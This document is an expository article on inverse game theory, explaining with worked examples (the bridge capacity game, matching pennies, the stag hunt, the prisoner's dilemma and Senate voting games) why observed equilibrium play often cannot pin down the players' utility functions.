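# Identifying utility functions from equilibrium play: why many sets of objectives explain the same behaviour, and what settles them

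## What does the observer see, and what is to be inferred?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what one party gets depends on what others do as well. A theorist usually starts with what each player wants and can do, and works out how they will act. In the inverse problem, an observer records how the players acted, assumes they were in equilibrium (each doing the best they could, given what the others did), and works out what preferences would have led them to act that way. Computer scientists call this inverse game theory. Economists and operations researchers study closely related problems under the names revealed preference, structural estimation and inverse optimisation.

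Economists ask the question partly to check their models. If no preferences could account for the data, something in the model is wrong. Engineers mostly want to predict behaviour. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, list traffic routing, electricity markets and online platforms as places where an operator who knew the participants' utilities could forecast what they will do. Designers of auctions and pricing rules need to know the utilities even more, because a new rule changes people's incentives, and behaviour under the old rule is a poor guide to behaviour under the new one unless the designer knows the utilities that produced it.

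These papers tend to assume that the observer knows the constraints and sees the actions, but never sees the payoffs. In a simulated market that Feik and colleagues use as a test case, 20 firms sell into 7 markets. The observer knows the most that each firm can deliver to each market, sees how much it does deliver, and has to infer production costs and the strength of demand. It is not always safe to assume that the constraints are known. Allen, Dickerson and Gabriel (2021), in *Using Inverse Optimization to Learn Cost Functions in Generalized Nash Games*, point to traffic research in which the road capacities have to be inferred.

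### Games and equilibria

In a game with $n$ players, player $i$ chooses an action $x_i$, which may be a number, a list of numbers or an item from a menu. The joint action $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ lists everyone's choices, and $x_{-i}$ lists the choices of everyone except player $i$. Player $i$'s utility function $u_i$ assigns a number to each joint action, higher for those the player prefers. Engineers often use a cost function instead, which is the utility function with its sign reversed, so the player minimises it.

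A player's feasible set contains the actions open to that player. The usual way to describe it is with a constraint function $g_i$: player $i$ may choose $x_i$ as long as $g_i(x) \le 0$. A best response is a feasible action that gives the player the highest utility available while the others' actions stay as they are. A joint action $x^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if every player's action in it is a best response, so that

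$$u_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; u_i(y_i, x_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every feasible } y_i.$$

This is an equilibrium in pure strategies, where each player chooses one action. Players can also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, and in a mixed equilibrium no player can raise their expected utility by changing their distribution. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that every action a player uses with positive probability must therefore bring the same expected utility, and no unused action may bring more. An observer gets an equation from each action the player sometimes takes, but only an inequality from each action the player never takes.

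In a generalized Nash equilibrium, each player's feasible set, meaning the actions open to that player, can depend on what the other players do. In the games John Nash wrote about in 1950 and 1951, it does not. Such dependence is common on roads. If several haulage firms use the same bridge, the number of lorries one firm can send across depends on how many the others send. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007) traces the idea of a generalized equilibrium to a 1952 paper by the economist Gérard Debreu, written as groundwork for the model of a whole economy that he and Kenneth Arrow published two years later.

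They also work through a two-player example that a bridge makes concrete. Suppose the bridge takes 1,000 lorries an hour. Firm 1 would ideally send 1,000 and firm 2 would ideally send 500, and each firm's displeasure grows with the square of its distance from its ideal. In thousands of lorries,

$$u_1 = -(x_1 - 1)^2, \qquad u_2 = -(x_2 - \tfrac12)^2, \qquad x_1 + x_2 \le 1.$$

A split of 600 and 400 is an equilibrium because both firms want to send more, but neither can while the other holds its number fixed, and neither wants to send fewer. A split of 400 and 600 is not an equilibrium because firm 2 would rather cut back to 500. Every split that fills the bridge and gives firm 1 at least 500 is an equilibrium, so the game has infinitely many, even though each firm's objective is fully specified.

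Some game theorists have refused to call this a game. Facchinei and Kanzow quote Tatsuro Ichiishi's 1983 objection that player $j$ would have to know the others' choices to know what $j$ may do, while the others would have to know $j$'s choice. This is a real difficulty for anyone predicting simultaneous play. It matters less to an observer inferring the players' objectives, who already has a joint action that satisfied the constraints, however the players arrived at it.

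### From data to utilities

A single equilibrium is the least informative kind of data. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2024) defines an inverse game as a game without its payoff functions, together with one observed strategy profile. A long record of play may still show only one equilibrium. In the setting that Barbara and colleagues study, two players repeatedly draw their actions from the same mixed equilibrium, so a million rounds would only let the observer estimate its probabilities very precisely.

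An observer can learn more when the same players act under several different, known constraints. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, give the example of drivers who find different roads closed on different days. Carvajal (2002), in *Testable Restrictions of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Continuous Domains*, gives a clean formal version. Each player picks a number from an interval, and each of finitely many observations records, for every player, the lowest and highest numbers available and the number picked. The choices in each observation must form an equilibrium under that observation's constraints, though there may be other equilibria that the players did not play.

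The most demanding case is the full map from constraints to equilibria. Carvajal contrasts his own data with those in a study that Yves Sprumont published in 2000, where the observer sees all the equilibria for every possible way of restricting each player to a nonempty subset of their actions. For two players with ten actions each, that means $(2^{10}-1)^2$, or 1,046,529, separate games. *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games* (2013), which deals with finite two-player games, allows some of the restricted games to go unobserved. The full map is still useful as a theoretical limit, because no selection from it can settle a question that the full map leaves open.

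One statement of the inverse problem covers all of these cases. The data are $T$ pairs $(g^t, x^t)$, where $g^t = (g_1^t, \dots, g_n^t)$ lists the players' constraint functions in observation $t$ and $x^t$ is the joint action they took. A utility profile $u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$, one utility function per player, rationalises the data if

$$u_i(x_i^t, x_{-i}^t) \;\ge\; u_i(y_i, x_{-i}^t) \quad \text{whenever } g_i^t(y_i, x_{-i}^t) \le 0,$$

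for every player $i$ and every observation $t$. The problem is to find all the profiles that do this, within some class $U$ that the observer is willing to consider. The set of them is the feasible payoff set. (With mixed strategies, expected utilities replace utilities.)

The utility functions in the statement carry no label $t$, so the same preferences have to account for every observation. The choice of $U$ also matters, because if $U$ allows players to be indifferent between all outcomes, every action is a best response for them and anything they do is an equilibrium. Carvajal excludes such players by requiring utility to be strongly concave in the player's own action, which leaves exactly one best response to any given behaviour of the others. Goktas and colleagues follow the more common practice of fixing a formula for the payoffs and searching only over its parameters.

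### Whether anything fits, and whether only one thing does

Testability concerns whether any utility profile in $U$ rationalises a given data set. A hypothesis of equilibrium play is testable if some conceivable data would leave the feasible payoff set empty. Identification concerns whether that set contains exactly one profile, up to changes that the observer regards as harmless. Ray, Carvajal and Snyder (2004) keep the two questions separate in their survey of the field, *Equilibrium Behaviour in Markets and Games*. The two questions are easily confused because a program that looks for utilities will usually print some, whether or not they are the only ones.

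The bridge example shows that observed play can fit many sets of utilities, only one, or none. Suppose the observer knows the form of the firms' utilities but not their ideal numbers. On the first day, the bridge takes 1,000 lorries, and firm 1 sends 750 and firm 2 sends 250. Ideals of 1,000 and 500 fit this, as do 5,000 and 300, or any others at or above what each firm sent, so the observer can identify only a lower limit for each firm's ideal. On the second day, the bridge takes 2,000 and the firms send 1,000 and 500. Since they left room unused, these must be their ideals, and the model is identified. If firm 1 then sends 1,200 on a third day, when the bridge takes 3,000, no fixed ideal fits both of the last two days and the feasible payoff set is empty.

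In econometrics, *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines identification in terms of what would be knowable given unlimited data of the type at hand. Two values of an unknown are observationally equivalent if both could be true given the same knowable facts, and the unknown is point identified if no two different values are ever equivalent. The identified set contains all the values equivalent to the true one. In the inverse problem, the knowable facts are the constraints and the equilibria, the unknown is the utility profile, and the identified set is the feasible payoff set. Because the definition already assumes unlimited data, collecting more data of the same kind cannot fix a failure of identification.

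A simulation by Allen and colleagues shows that estimated costs can reproduce behaviour almost exactly and still be wrong. They drew random travel costs for the 48 one-way roads of a small grid and had ten players route traffic across it, subject to shared capacity limits. They repeated this for all 240 combinations of start and destination, then tried to recover the costs from the traffic alone. The model with the recovered costs reproduced the flows almost exactly, with a total discrepancy of about 0.000008 over all players, journeys and roads. But the estimated basic cost of using each road, before any congestion, was off by about 3.2 on a typical road (their overall error of 22.4 spread over 48 roads), where the true costs lay between 2 and 10. The congestion coefficients were much closer, with a typical error of about 0.36. These errors remained even though the data covered more than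 one equilibrium, since every journey imposed different constraints on the players.

Allen and colleagues count this as a success, and it is one for predicting the same journeys on the same roads. Feik and colleagues also accept that predictions can be perfect even when the parameters are wrong, and they judge their method mainly by its predictions. Such predictions are less useful to anyone who wants to know what the drivers care about or how they would react to a toll.

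### The first-order condition

When actions are continuous and utilities are smooth, writing the equilibrium condition in terms of gradients makes the inverse problem much easier to see. If no constraint holds with equality at an equilibrium $x$, player $i$ can move a little in any direction. None of these moves can raise $u_i$, so the gradient of $u_i$ with respect to the player's own action must be zero. *Social Game for Building Energy Efficiency* (2014) uses this condition to estimate the utilities of a building's occupants, since all the observed equilibria lay strictly inside the constraints.

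If a constraint is active, the gradient need not be zero. The player may want to go further and be unable to. What equilibrium requires is that the direction in which utility rises fastest should point straight into the constraint:

$$\nabla_{x_i} u_i(x) = \lambda_i \, \nabla_{x_i} g_i(x), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_i \, g_i(x) = 0.$$

In words, the gradient of the player's utility in their own action equals a non-negative multiplier times the gradient of their constraint, and the multiplier is zero unless the constraint is active. With several constraints, the right-hand side is a sum of such terms, each with its own multiplier. The multiplier is the utility the player would gain per unit if the constraint were loosened slightly. At the 600–400 split of the bridge, with the original ideals, the multiplier is 0.8 for firm 1, which is 400 lorries short of its ideal, and 0.2 for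 firm 2, which is 100 short.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, written once for each player. Facchinei and Kanzow state when one may use them in place of the definition of equilibrium. Every equilibrium satisfies the KKT conditions if the constraints are regular enough at that point; for convex constraints, it suffices that some action satisfies them all strictly. Conversely, a joint action that satisfies the KKT conditions is an equilibrium if each player's utility is concave in their own action and each feasible set is closed and convex. *NashOpt* (2025), which describes software for computing these equilibria, warns that without such assumptions, solving the conditions is a heuristic that can return points that are not equilibria.

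When players share a constraint, each may have a different multiplier for it, as the two firms do. Many methods, including that of Allen and colleagues, assume the multipliers are equal. On the bridge, this assumption rules out every equilibrium except the 750–250 split. It also makes the selected equilibrium depend on the units of utility. Facchinei and Kanzow show that doubling the second player's utility, which doesn't change that player's preferences, moves the equal-multiplier equilibrium to two thirds and one third.

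The observer knows the constraint and sees the action, and so knows the constraint's gradient in the condition. The multiplier and the utility's gradient, which the observer wants to infer, are unknown. Ren and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, illustrate the problem with two cars that each try to follow an intended path while keeping a safe distance from each other. If one car turns sharply, it may have been following its intended path or avoiding the other car. For the linear constraints they study, the equilibrium is also an equilibrium of a game with no safety constraint, in which each car's cost has an extra linear term equal to the multiplier times the constraint's coefficients. A car that swerves to avoid a collision therefore behaves exactly like a car with a different intended path and nothing in its way. Ren and Kamgarpour first estimate the combined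 term and then use the known constraint to separate the aim from the multiplier. Both steps can have more than one solution, and their algorithm picks one.

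## Why does a single equilibrium leave the utilities open?

A game has far more payoffs than equilibrium conditions, so many different utilities satisfy all the conditions. The number depends on the type of equilibrium the observer sees, and can usually be counted.

### Constant utilities

Any behaviour is an equilibrium if every player is indifferent between all outcomes. Goktas and colleagues call such a game a constant game and point out that it solves every inverse game. Excluding constant games helps little, because the equilibrium conditions in a finite game are linear in the payoffs. If some payoffs fit the behaviour, the same payoffs divided by a thousand also fit, and dividing by larger numbers brings the game as close to a constant game as the observer likes.

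A stronger remedy is to penalise games in which almost any behaviour is an equilibrium. Honorio and Ortiz (2012), in *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, treat votes in the US Senate as pure equilibria of a game in which senators influence one another. If nobody influences anybody and nobody leans either way, every possible pattern of votes is an equilibrium. To avoid that answer, they assume that each observation is drawn with some fixed probability from the game's equilibria, and otherwise from all the other patterns, with equal chances within each group. A game with two equilibria that cover all the data then gives each of them a probability near one half. With ten voters, the game without influence or leanings spreads its probability over 1,024 patterns and gets the lowest possible score. This works, but it depends on the assumption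 about how equilibria are picked. If the players happen never to choose one of the true game's equilibria, the true game's score falls.

### One pure equilibrium of a finite game

Suppose two players have $n$ actions each ($n$ counts actions from here on, not players), so each player's utility is a table of $n^2$ payoffs. Suppose the observer sees a single pair of actions. The row player's payoff at that pair must be at least as high as the other $n-1$ payoffs in the same column, which the row player could have reached by changing only their own action. That gives $n-1$ inequalities among $n$ payoffs, and the other $n^2-n$ payoffs can be anything.

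Inequalities reduce the volume of the set of payoffs that fit, but not its dimension. Suppose each player has $n$ actions and every payoff is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The observed action would then be the row player's best reply with probability $1/n$, and both players' conditions would hold with probability $1/n^2$. With ten actions each, about one random game in a hundred would fit. Finding a game that fits is easy. *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2022) notes that one can assign the lowest cost to the actions the players took.

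Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how different the games that fit a single equilibrium can be. In their version of the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Both get 3 if they both hunt stag, 1 if they both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both equilibria. An observer who sees only the stag equilibrium learns one inequality per player, which is that the hunter would not gain by switching to hare alone.

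One game that fits pays each hunter 2 if both hunt stag, 0 if they split up and −1 if both hunt hare. Stag is then better whatever the other does, so hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium. Another game that fits pays each hunter 2 if both hunt stag and −10 if both hunt hare. If they split up, the one who hunts hare gets 2 and the other gets −1. This game has two extra equilibria, in each of which one hunter hunts hare and the other hunts stag. These depend on an exact tie, since a hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 2 either way. An observer willing to rule out ties could discard this game, but would still not know whether hunting hare together is an equilibrium.

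Constant or otherwise odd utilities can also fit the behaviour of a person deciding alone. But as Freihaut and Ramponi point out, that person values all their optimal choices equally, whereas different equilibria of one game can be worth very different amounts to the players. A wrong guess about the payoffs can therefore add or remove outcomes that matter greatly.

### One mixed equilibrium

In a fully mixed equilibrium, both players use all their actions, so every condition is an equation. Let $a_{kj}$ be the row player's payoff when the row player takes action $k$ and the column player takes action $j$, and let $y_j$ be the probability with which the column player takes action $j$. Since all the row player's actions must bring the same expected payoff,

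$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (a_{1j} - a_{kj})\, y_j = 0 \qquad \text{for } k = 2, \dots, n.$$

*A vector bundle approach to Nash equilibria* (Abo, Portakal and Sodomaco, 2025) uses this system with the payoffs given and the probabilities unknown. Adding the requirement that the probabilities sum to one gives $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns, and almost every such game has at most one fully mixed equilibrium. In the inverse problem, the same $n-1$ equations constrain $n^2$ unknown payoffs.

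The equations are independent, because payoffs from row $k$ appear in equation $k$ and in no other (row 1 appears in all of them). Each one therefore removes one dimension, and the payoffs that fit form a linear space of dimension

$$n^2 - (n-1) = n^2 - n + 1.$$

One can also build these payoffs directly. Fill in the first $n-1$ columns of the table with any numbers, and pick any number $v$ for the expected payoff that all actions are to share. The last column then has to be

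$$a_{kn} = \frac{1}{y_n}\Big(v - \sum_{j<n} a_{kj}\, y_j\Big),$$

and the free choices number $n(n-1)+1$, the same as before. With two actions, 3 of the 4 dimensions remain open. With three actions it is 7 of 9, and with ten actions 91 of 100. More players make it worse. If three players have three actions each, every player has 27 payoffs and the observer gets two equations about them.

The row player's equations contain the column player's probabilities, not the row player's own. How often a player takes each action is therefore evidence about the *opponent's* payoffs, and a player's most frequent action need not be their favourite. According to Freihaut and Ramponi, there are too few equations because payoffs depend on everyone's actions together, while each player's strategy covers only that player's actions.

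When a player uses only $k$ of its $n$ actions, the utilities must satisfy $k-1$ equations and $n-k$ inequalities, which leaves $n^2-k+1$ dimensions. A small change in play can change these counts by bringing another action into use. In an example from Barbara and colleagues, the player has two actions and the opponent always does the same thing. If the player always takes the second action, that action's loss must be no greater than the first's, but if the player takes the first action even once in a million rounds, the two losses must be equal.

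### Matching pennies and coordination

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. The row player wins if the pennies match, and the column player wins if they differ. *Higher-Order Game Theory* (2015) describes the players' goals as coordination and differentiation. *The IMP game* (2016) notes that in the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads half the time.

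Now suppose the column player also wins when the pennies match. This is a pure coordination game, and mixing half and half is still an equilibrium. If the row player is equally likely to show heads or tails, the column player wins half the time whatever they do.

| Row player's penny, column player's penny | Row player's payoff in both games | Column player's payoff in matching pennies | Column player's payoff in coordination |
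|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| heads, tails | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| tails, heads | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| tails, tails | 1 | −1 | 1 |

An observer who sees half-and-half play cannot tell these games apart, though the column player's interests in one are the reverse of those in the other. The difference matters when the situation changes. If the column player could see the row player's penny first, the column player would win every round of matching pennies and the row player would lose, whereas both would win every round of the coordination game. The coordination game also has two equilibria that matching pennies lacks, one with both players choosing heads and one with both choosing tails.

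The dimension count shows exactly what is missing. Write $b$ for the column player's payoffs, with the row player's penny first. The column player is willing to mix if

$$b_{HH} + b_{TH} = b_{HT} + b_{TT}.$$

In every table that satisfies this, the column player gets $r + s$ when the pennies match and $r - s$ when they differ, where $r$ can depend on whether the row player shows heads or tails. That makes three free numbers, in agreement with the formula $n^2-n+1$. The two values of $r$ depend only on the row player's action, so they don't affect what the column player does. The third number, $s$, measures how much the column player wants to match. It is 1 in the coordination game and −1 in matching pennies, and half-and-half play is consistent with every value of $s$. The observer learns only that the column player has as much at stake in matching heads as in matching tails.

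The same thing happens in larger games. The equations for a fully mixed equilibrium have zero on one side, so if a table of payoffs satisfies them, the table with every sign reversed does too. We therefore can't tell from a fully mixed equilibrium whether a player likes or dislikes the things they appear to care about.

A pure equilibrium gives information about the sign of a payoff difference but not its size. In the stag hunt, the observer can learn from the equilibrium where both players hunt stag that joining a stag hunter is no loss, but not how much it is worth. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunter goes after stag a quarter of the time. From it, the observer could infer that joining a stag hunter makes three times as much difference to a player as joining a hare hunter, but not whether either is a gain or a loss.

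### Continuous actions

When actions are continuous and no constraint is active, the zero-gradient condition gives $m$ equations for a player whose action consists of $m$ numbers. These equations restrict the player's utility function only at the observed joint action. The function has a value at every joint action, so unless the observer assumes some formula for it, infinitely many dimensions remain undetermined.

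Assuming a formula can hide the problem. On the second day of the bridge example, the observer could read off the firms' ideals (1,000 and 500 lorries) because the formula had one unknown per firm. Suppose firm 1's ideal depends on its rival's traffic, so that in thousands of lorries

$$u_1 = -(x_1 - a + b\,x_2)^2.$$

The zero gradient now gives $a - b/2 = 1$, one equation in two unknowns. Firm 1 may ignore its rival ($a=1$, $b=0$), withdraw one lorry for each one that firm 2 adds ($a=1.5$, $b=1$), or add one for each ($a=0.5$, $b=-1$). If firm 2 closed down, firm 1 would send 1,000 lorries in the first case, 1,500 in the second and 500 in the third. As in matching pennies, the observer cannot even tell in which direction one player's action changes what the other wants to do.

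Active constraints make the gradient itself uncertain. Suppose a firm may send at most 1,000 lorries across each of two bridges, and sends 1,000 across each. More traffic on either bridge must leave the firm at least as well off, so both components of its gradient are zero or positive. The observer can't infer their sizes, because the firm may value the second bridge a hundred times as much as the first, or not at all. If a single permit instead allowed 1,000 lorries in total and the firm sent 500 across each bridge, only one constraint would be active, and the observer could infer that an extra lorry is worth the same to the firm on either bridge.

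*Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) states the general result for one decision-maker with a linear objective and linear constraints, a setting that also describes a player whose opponents' actions stay fixed. The paper uses costs, so the signs are reversed here for utility. The KKT conditions allow any utility gradient that is a non-negative combination of the active constraints' gradients, and these possible gradients form a cone. If no constraint is active, the cone contains only the zero vector, so a player with a linear objective must be indifferent between all available actions. With one active constraint, the cone is a ray, which fixes the gradient's direction but not its length. At a vertex, where the active constraints completely determine the decision, the cone has as many dimensions as the gradient has components.

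A sharper corner leaves a wider cone. In two dimensions, a corner with an angle of $\alpha$ degrees leaves a cone of $180-\alpha$ degrees. A right angle therefore leaves 90 of the 360 degrees of directions possible, and a 30-degree corner leaves 150.

Ahmadi and colleagues show that if the objective is linear, the feasible set is bounded and the costs come from a distribution with a density, the optimal decision is a single vertex with probability one. A line of equally good decisions appears only if the cost vector is exactly perpendicular to an edge, which has probability zero. So although the optimal decision is almost always unique, it almost never determines the objective. Players with curved utilities may stop on an edge or in the interior, where the gradient is better determined.

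Fixing the scale of the costs does not generally help. If the observer requires the cost vector to have length one, infinitely many vectors still fit at any vertex in two or more dimensions. Requiring costs to be non-negative and sum to one can leave a single answer. In one of Ahmadi and colleagues' examples, the costs that fit are all the non-negative combinations of $(1,0)$ and $(1,-1)$, and only $(1,0)$ meets the requirement. But the ban on negative costs is what rules out every combination that includes $(1,-1)$, so the answer would be wrong if the decision-maker's costs were in fact $(1,-1)$.

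### Seeing the same equilibrium again

Repeated observations help when the observer cannot see the equilibrium precisely. Ahmadi and colleagues consider, for example, a patient who writes down what they eat every day for months, where each day's record is a noisy measurement of one underlying diet. With $K$ records, their estimate of the decision has an expected error of at most $2\sigma/\sqrt{K}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise, so a hundred times as many records cut the bound to a tenth. But the cone of objectives that fit depends only on the decision, so once the observer knows the decision exactly, further records do not change the cone.

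The same is true of mixed equilibria. In matching pennies, $s$ could still be any number, however many rounds the observer records. Barbara and colleagues work out the separate, statistical question of how many rounds it takes to estimate the set of payoffs that fit the play well.

To narrow the set, the observer needs different equilibria or a different kind of information. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) considers an observer who also learns each player's average payoff, as when firms publish their quarterly revenue. If the players take actions $i$ and $j$ together with probability $e_{ij}$, the row player's payoffs $a_{ij}$ and average payoff $v$ satisfy one more equation, $\sum_{i,j} e_{ij}\, a_{ij} = v$. Seeing the same equilibrium again gives the same equation. With $n$ actions per player, determining all $n^2$ payoffs from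 these equations alone would therefore take $n^2$ linearly independent equilibria, or 100 for ten actions each, which might come from markets where the firms play nearly the same game.

### Knowing all the equilibria

It would be natural to expect that someone who knew every equilibrium of a game could work out its payoffs. Ghoshal and Honorio (2016), in *From Behavior to Sparse Graphical Games*, report that this is impossible in general for the games that Honorio and Ortiz use to study voting, and they credit the two with the finding. In these linear influence games, each player chooses $+1$ (yes) or $-1$ (no), and player $i$'s utility is

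$$u_i = x_i\Big(\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, x_j - b_i\Big).$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is the influence of player $j$ on player $i$, and the threshold $b_i$ reflects how far player $i$ leans towards voting no. Different combinations of weights and thresholds can produce the same set of pure equilibria, in which case they all fit the votes equally well.

Honorio and Ortiz give three games, each with three players and thresholds of zero. In the first, player 2 follows player 1 and player 3 follows player 2. In the second, players 2 and 3 both follow player 1. In the third, each player is influenced equally by the other two. In all three games, the pure equilibria are everyone voting yes and everyone voting no. A political scientist therefore could not tell from the votes, however many there were, whether player 1 leads the group.

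Honorio and Ortiz note that mixed equilibria would distinguish these three games. In the first two, nobody influences player 1, so player 1 can vote at random while the others vote yes. In the third, player 1 would strictly prefer to vote yes too. Ghoshal and Honorio's method assumes that every player earns a strictly positive payoff at every equilibrium. This rules out any player whom nobody influences, and therefore the first two games.

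Neither mixed equilibria nor that assumption solves the problem in general. Suppose three players form a ring, in which player 1 follows player 2, player 2 follows player 3 and player 3 follows player 1, all with a weight of 1. A player votes at random only if the player they follow is equally likely to vote yes or no. That player is then also voting at random, so the same condition applies to them, and so on round the ring. The ring therefore has three equilibria: all yes, all no, and everyone tossing a fair coin. The game in which everyone is swayed equally by both others has exactly the same three, as checking the cases shows. Payoffs at the pure equilibria are strictly positive in both games. Even a complete list of equilibria, pure and mixed, is therefore not enough to determine who influences whom.

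Honorio and Ortiz accept this ambiguity because they want to predict joint votes, and knowing the equilibria is enough for that. Ghoshal and Honorio also aim to recover only the set of pure equilibria. Under their assumptions, they can do this exactly from a number of votes that grows with the logarithm of the number of players. Among games that predict equally well, Honorio and Ortiz prefer the one with the fewest links because it is easier to read. Their chart of the 2007–09 Senate shows Barack Obama directly influencing only one colleague, Russ Feingold. They warn that voting data of this kind could never confirm such a link and that controlled experiments would be needed.

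The ring and the game of mutual influence differ in how players would act outside equilibrium. If player 2 votes yes and player 3 votes no, player 1 votes yes in the ring but has no preference in the other game. Player 1 never faces that situation if the players are always in equilibrium.

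## Which differences between utilities can no equilibrium reveal?

An observer who can restrict the players' actions can create situations that equilibrium play would otherwise never reach. In the voting games above, restricting player 2 to voting yes and player 3 to voting no would distinguish the ring from the game of mutual influence. But even an observer who could impose every possible set of constraints, and knew every equilibrium under each, could not detect some differences between utilities.

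### Scale and shift

Take any utility function $u_i$, a positive number $\alpha_i$ and any function $c_i$ of the other players' actions, and let

$$u_i'(x) = \alpha_i\, u_i(x) + c_i(x_{-i}).$$

When player $i$ compares two actions $x_i$ and $y_i$, the others' actions are the same on both sides, so $c_i$ cancels:

$$u_i'(x_i, x_{-i}) - u_i'(y_i, x_{-i}) = \alpha_i \big[\, u_i(x_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) \,\big].$$

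The two differences have the same sign, so the player ranks the available actions in the same order under $u_i$ and $u_i'$. This holds whichever actions the constraints allow, even if the allowed actions depend on what the others do. It also holds when the others randomise, because $c_i$ then averages out to a number that player $i$'s own action doesn't affect. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, gives the proof for finite games with any number of players. With smooth utilities, the first-order condition gives the same result, because $c_i$ has no gradient in the player's own action and $\alpha_i$ scales the utility's gradient and the Lagrange multiplier equally.

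Two utility profiles are strategically equivalent if they give every player the same best responses to everything the others might do, including randomising. Profiles that differ only in scale and shift are therefore strategically equivalent. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) uses the term more narrowly, for profiles that differ only in the shift.

The shift contains one free number for each combination of the other players' actions. In a two-player game with ten actions each, it accounts for 10 of the 100 dimensions of a player's payoff table, and the scale adds one more. At least 11 dimensions therefore remain undetermined, however much equilibrium data is available. A single fully mixed equilibrium leaves 91 undetermined.

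In two-by-two games the two counts are equal. After one mixed equilibrium of matching pennies, the column player's payoffs had three free numbers, the two values of $r$ and the value of $s$. No equilibrium can reveal the values of $r$, which are a shift, or the size of $s$, which is a scale. The sign of $s$ can be revealed by allowing the row player to show only heads, because the column player would then show heads if $s$ is positive and tails if it is negative.

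### The prisoner's dilemma without the dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

Now subtract 4 from a player's payoff whenever the *other* player cooperates. This is a shift, so it changes no best response.

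| Own action, other's action | Original payoff | After subtracting 4 when the other cooperates | Normalised payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| defect, cooperate | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A player still gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates, and 1 if the other defects. But mutual defection now gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each −1, so both prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Subtracting any number above 2 would have had the same effect.

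Both games have the same equilibria under every constraint. For example, if one player must cooperate, the other defects in both games. But forcing both to cooperate would make each player better off by 2 in the original game and worse off by 2 in the altered one.

The last column of the table comes from a standard way of choosing one utility function to represent all those that differ by a shift. Candogan and colleagues normalise a game by making each player's payoffs add up to zero over that player's own actions, for every combination of the others' actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means subtracting 4 when the other player cooperates and 0.5 when the other defects. The normalised game has no dilemma either, because both players get more from mutual defection than from mutual cooperation. Normalising doesn't change the equilibria, but anyone who read the normalised payoffs as a measure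 of the players' welfare would conclude that mutual defection was good for them.

### Welfare and envy

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. Candogan and colleagues show that changing only the shift can make a game's equilibria coincide with its Pareto-optimal outcomes. One way to do this for pure equilibria is to subtract from each player's payoff the most that player could have got against the others' actions. Each player's payoff is then zero if the player is giving a best response and negative otherwise. Everybody therefore gets zero at a pure equilibrium, and somebody gets less at any other pure outcome. So if the game has a pure equilibrium, its pure equilibria are exactly its Pareto-optimal pure outcomes.

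It is just as easy to make an equilibrium look very bad for the players. Suppose we take a pure equilibrium of a two-player game and subtract a large number from each player's payoff whenever the other player chooses their equilibrium action. Play doesn't change, but both players would now be better off if both did something else. So an economist who sees only equilibrium play can't tell whether competition between the players is wasteful.

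The scale causes a separate problem when adding up utilities. In the original bridge example, the two firms' total loss is 0.125 under the 750–250 split and 0.17 under the 600–400 split, so the first looks better. If firm 2's utility is multiplied by ten, the totals become about 0.69 and 0.26, and the second looks better. Firm 2 behaves the same way at either scale. Choosing between the splits therefore requires a judgement about how much one firm's loss matters compared with the other's, and the firms' behaviour provides no evidence about that.

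Envy can be impossible to detect for the same reason as welfare. Suppose two salespeople, Ana and Ben, earn commission in separate districts, and Ana resents every euro Ben earns. She can't affect his sales, so her resentment depends only on his actions. It belongs to $c_i$ and has no effect on how hard she works. If they could poach each other's customers, her resentment would give her an extra reason to poach, and this could show up in the data. Equilibrium play can reveal how much a player cares about others only where the player's own actions affect them.

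For the same reason, equilibrium play cannot reveal how much a player gains when the other cooperates instead of defecting. A player who cooperates gains 3 from the other's cooperation in the original dilemma but loses 1 in the altered game, and a suitable shift in payoffs would produce any other number.

### Pure play reveals only rankings

If the observer sees only pure strategies, even more of the utility function is out of reach. Let $f$ be a function that increases strictly in its first argument, and let

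$$u_i'(x) = f\big(u_i(x),\, x_{-i}\big).$$

Here $f$ can stretch or squeeze the player's utility differently for each combination of the others' actions. The condition for a pure equilibrium only compares utilities at the same $x_{-i}$, so applying $f$ leaves the pure equilibria unchanged under every constraint.

This leaves player $i$'s ranking of their own actions for each combination of the others' actions. An observer who knows the pure equilibria under every constraint on the players' actions can recover this whole ranking by looking at the cases where player $i$ has two actions and everyone else has one. The equilibria in each case show which action player $i$ prefers, or that the player is indifferent.

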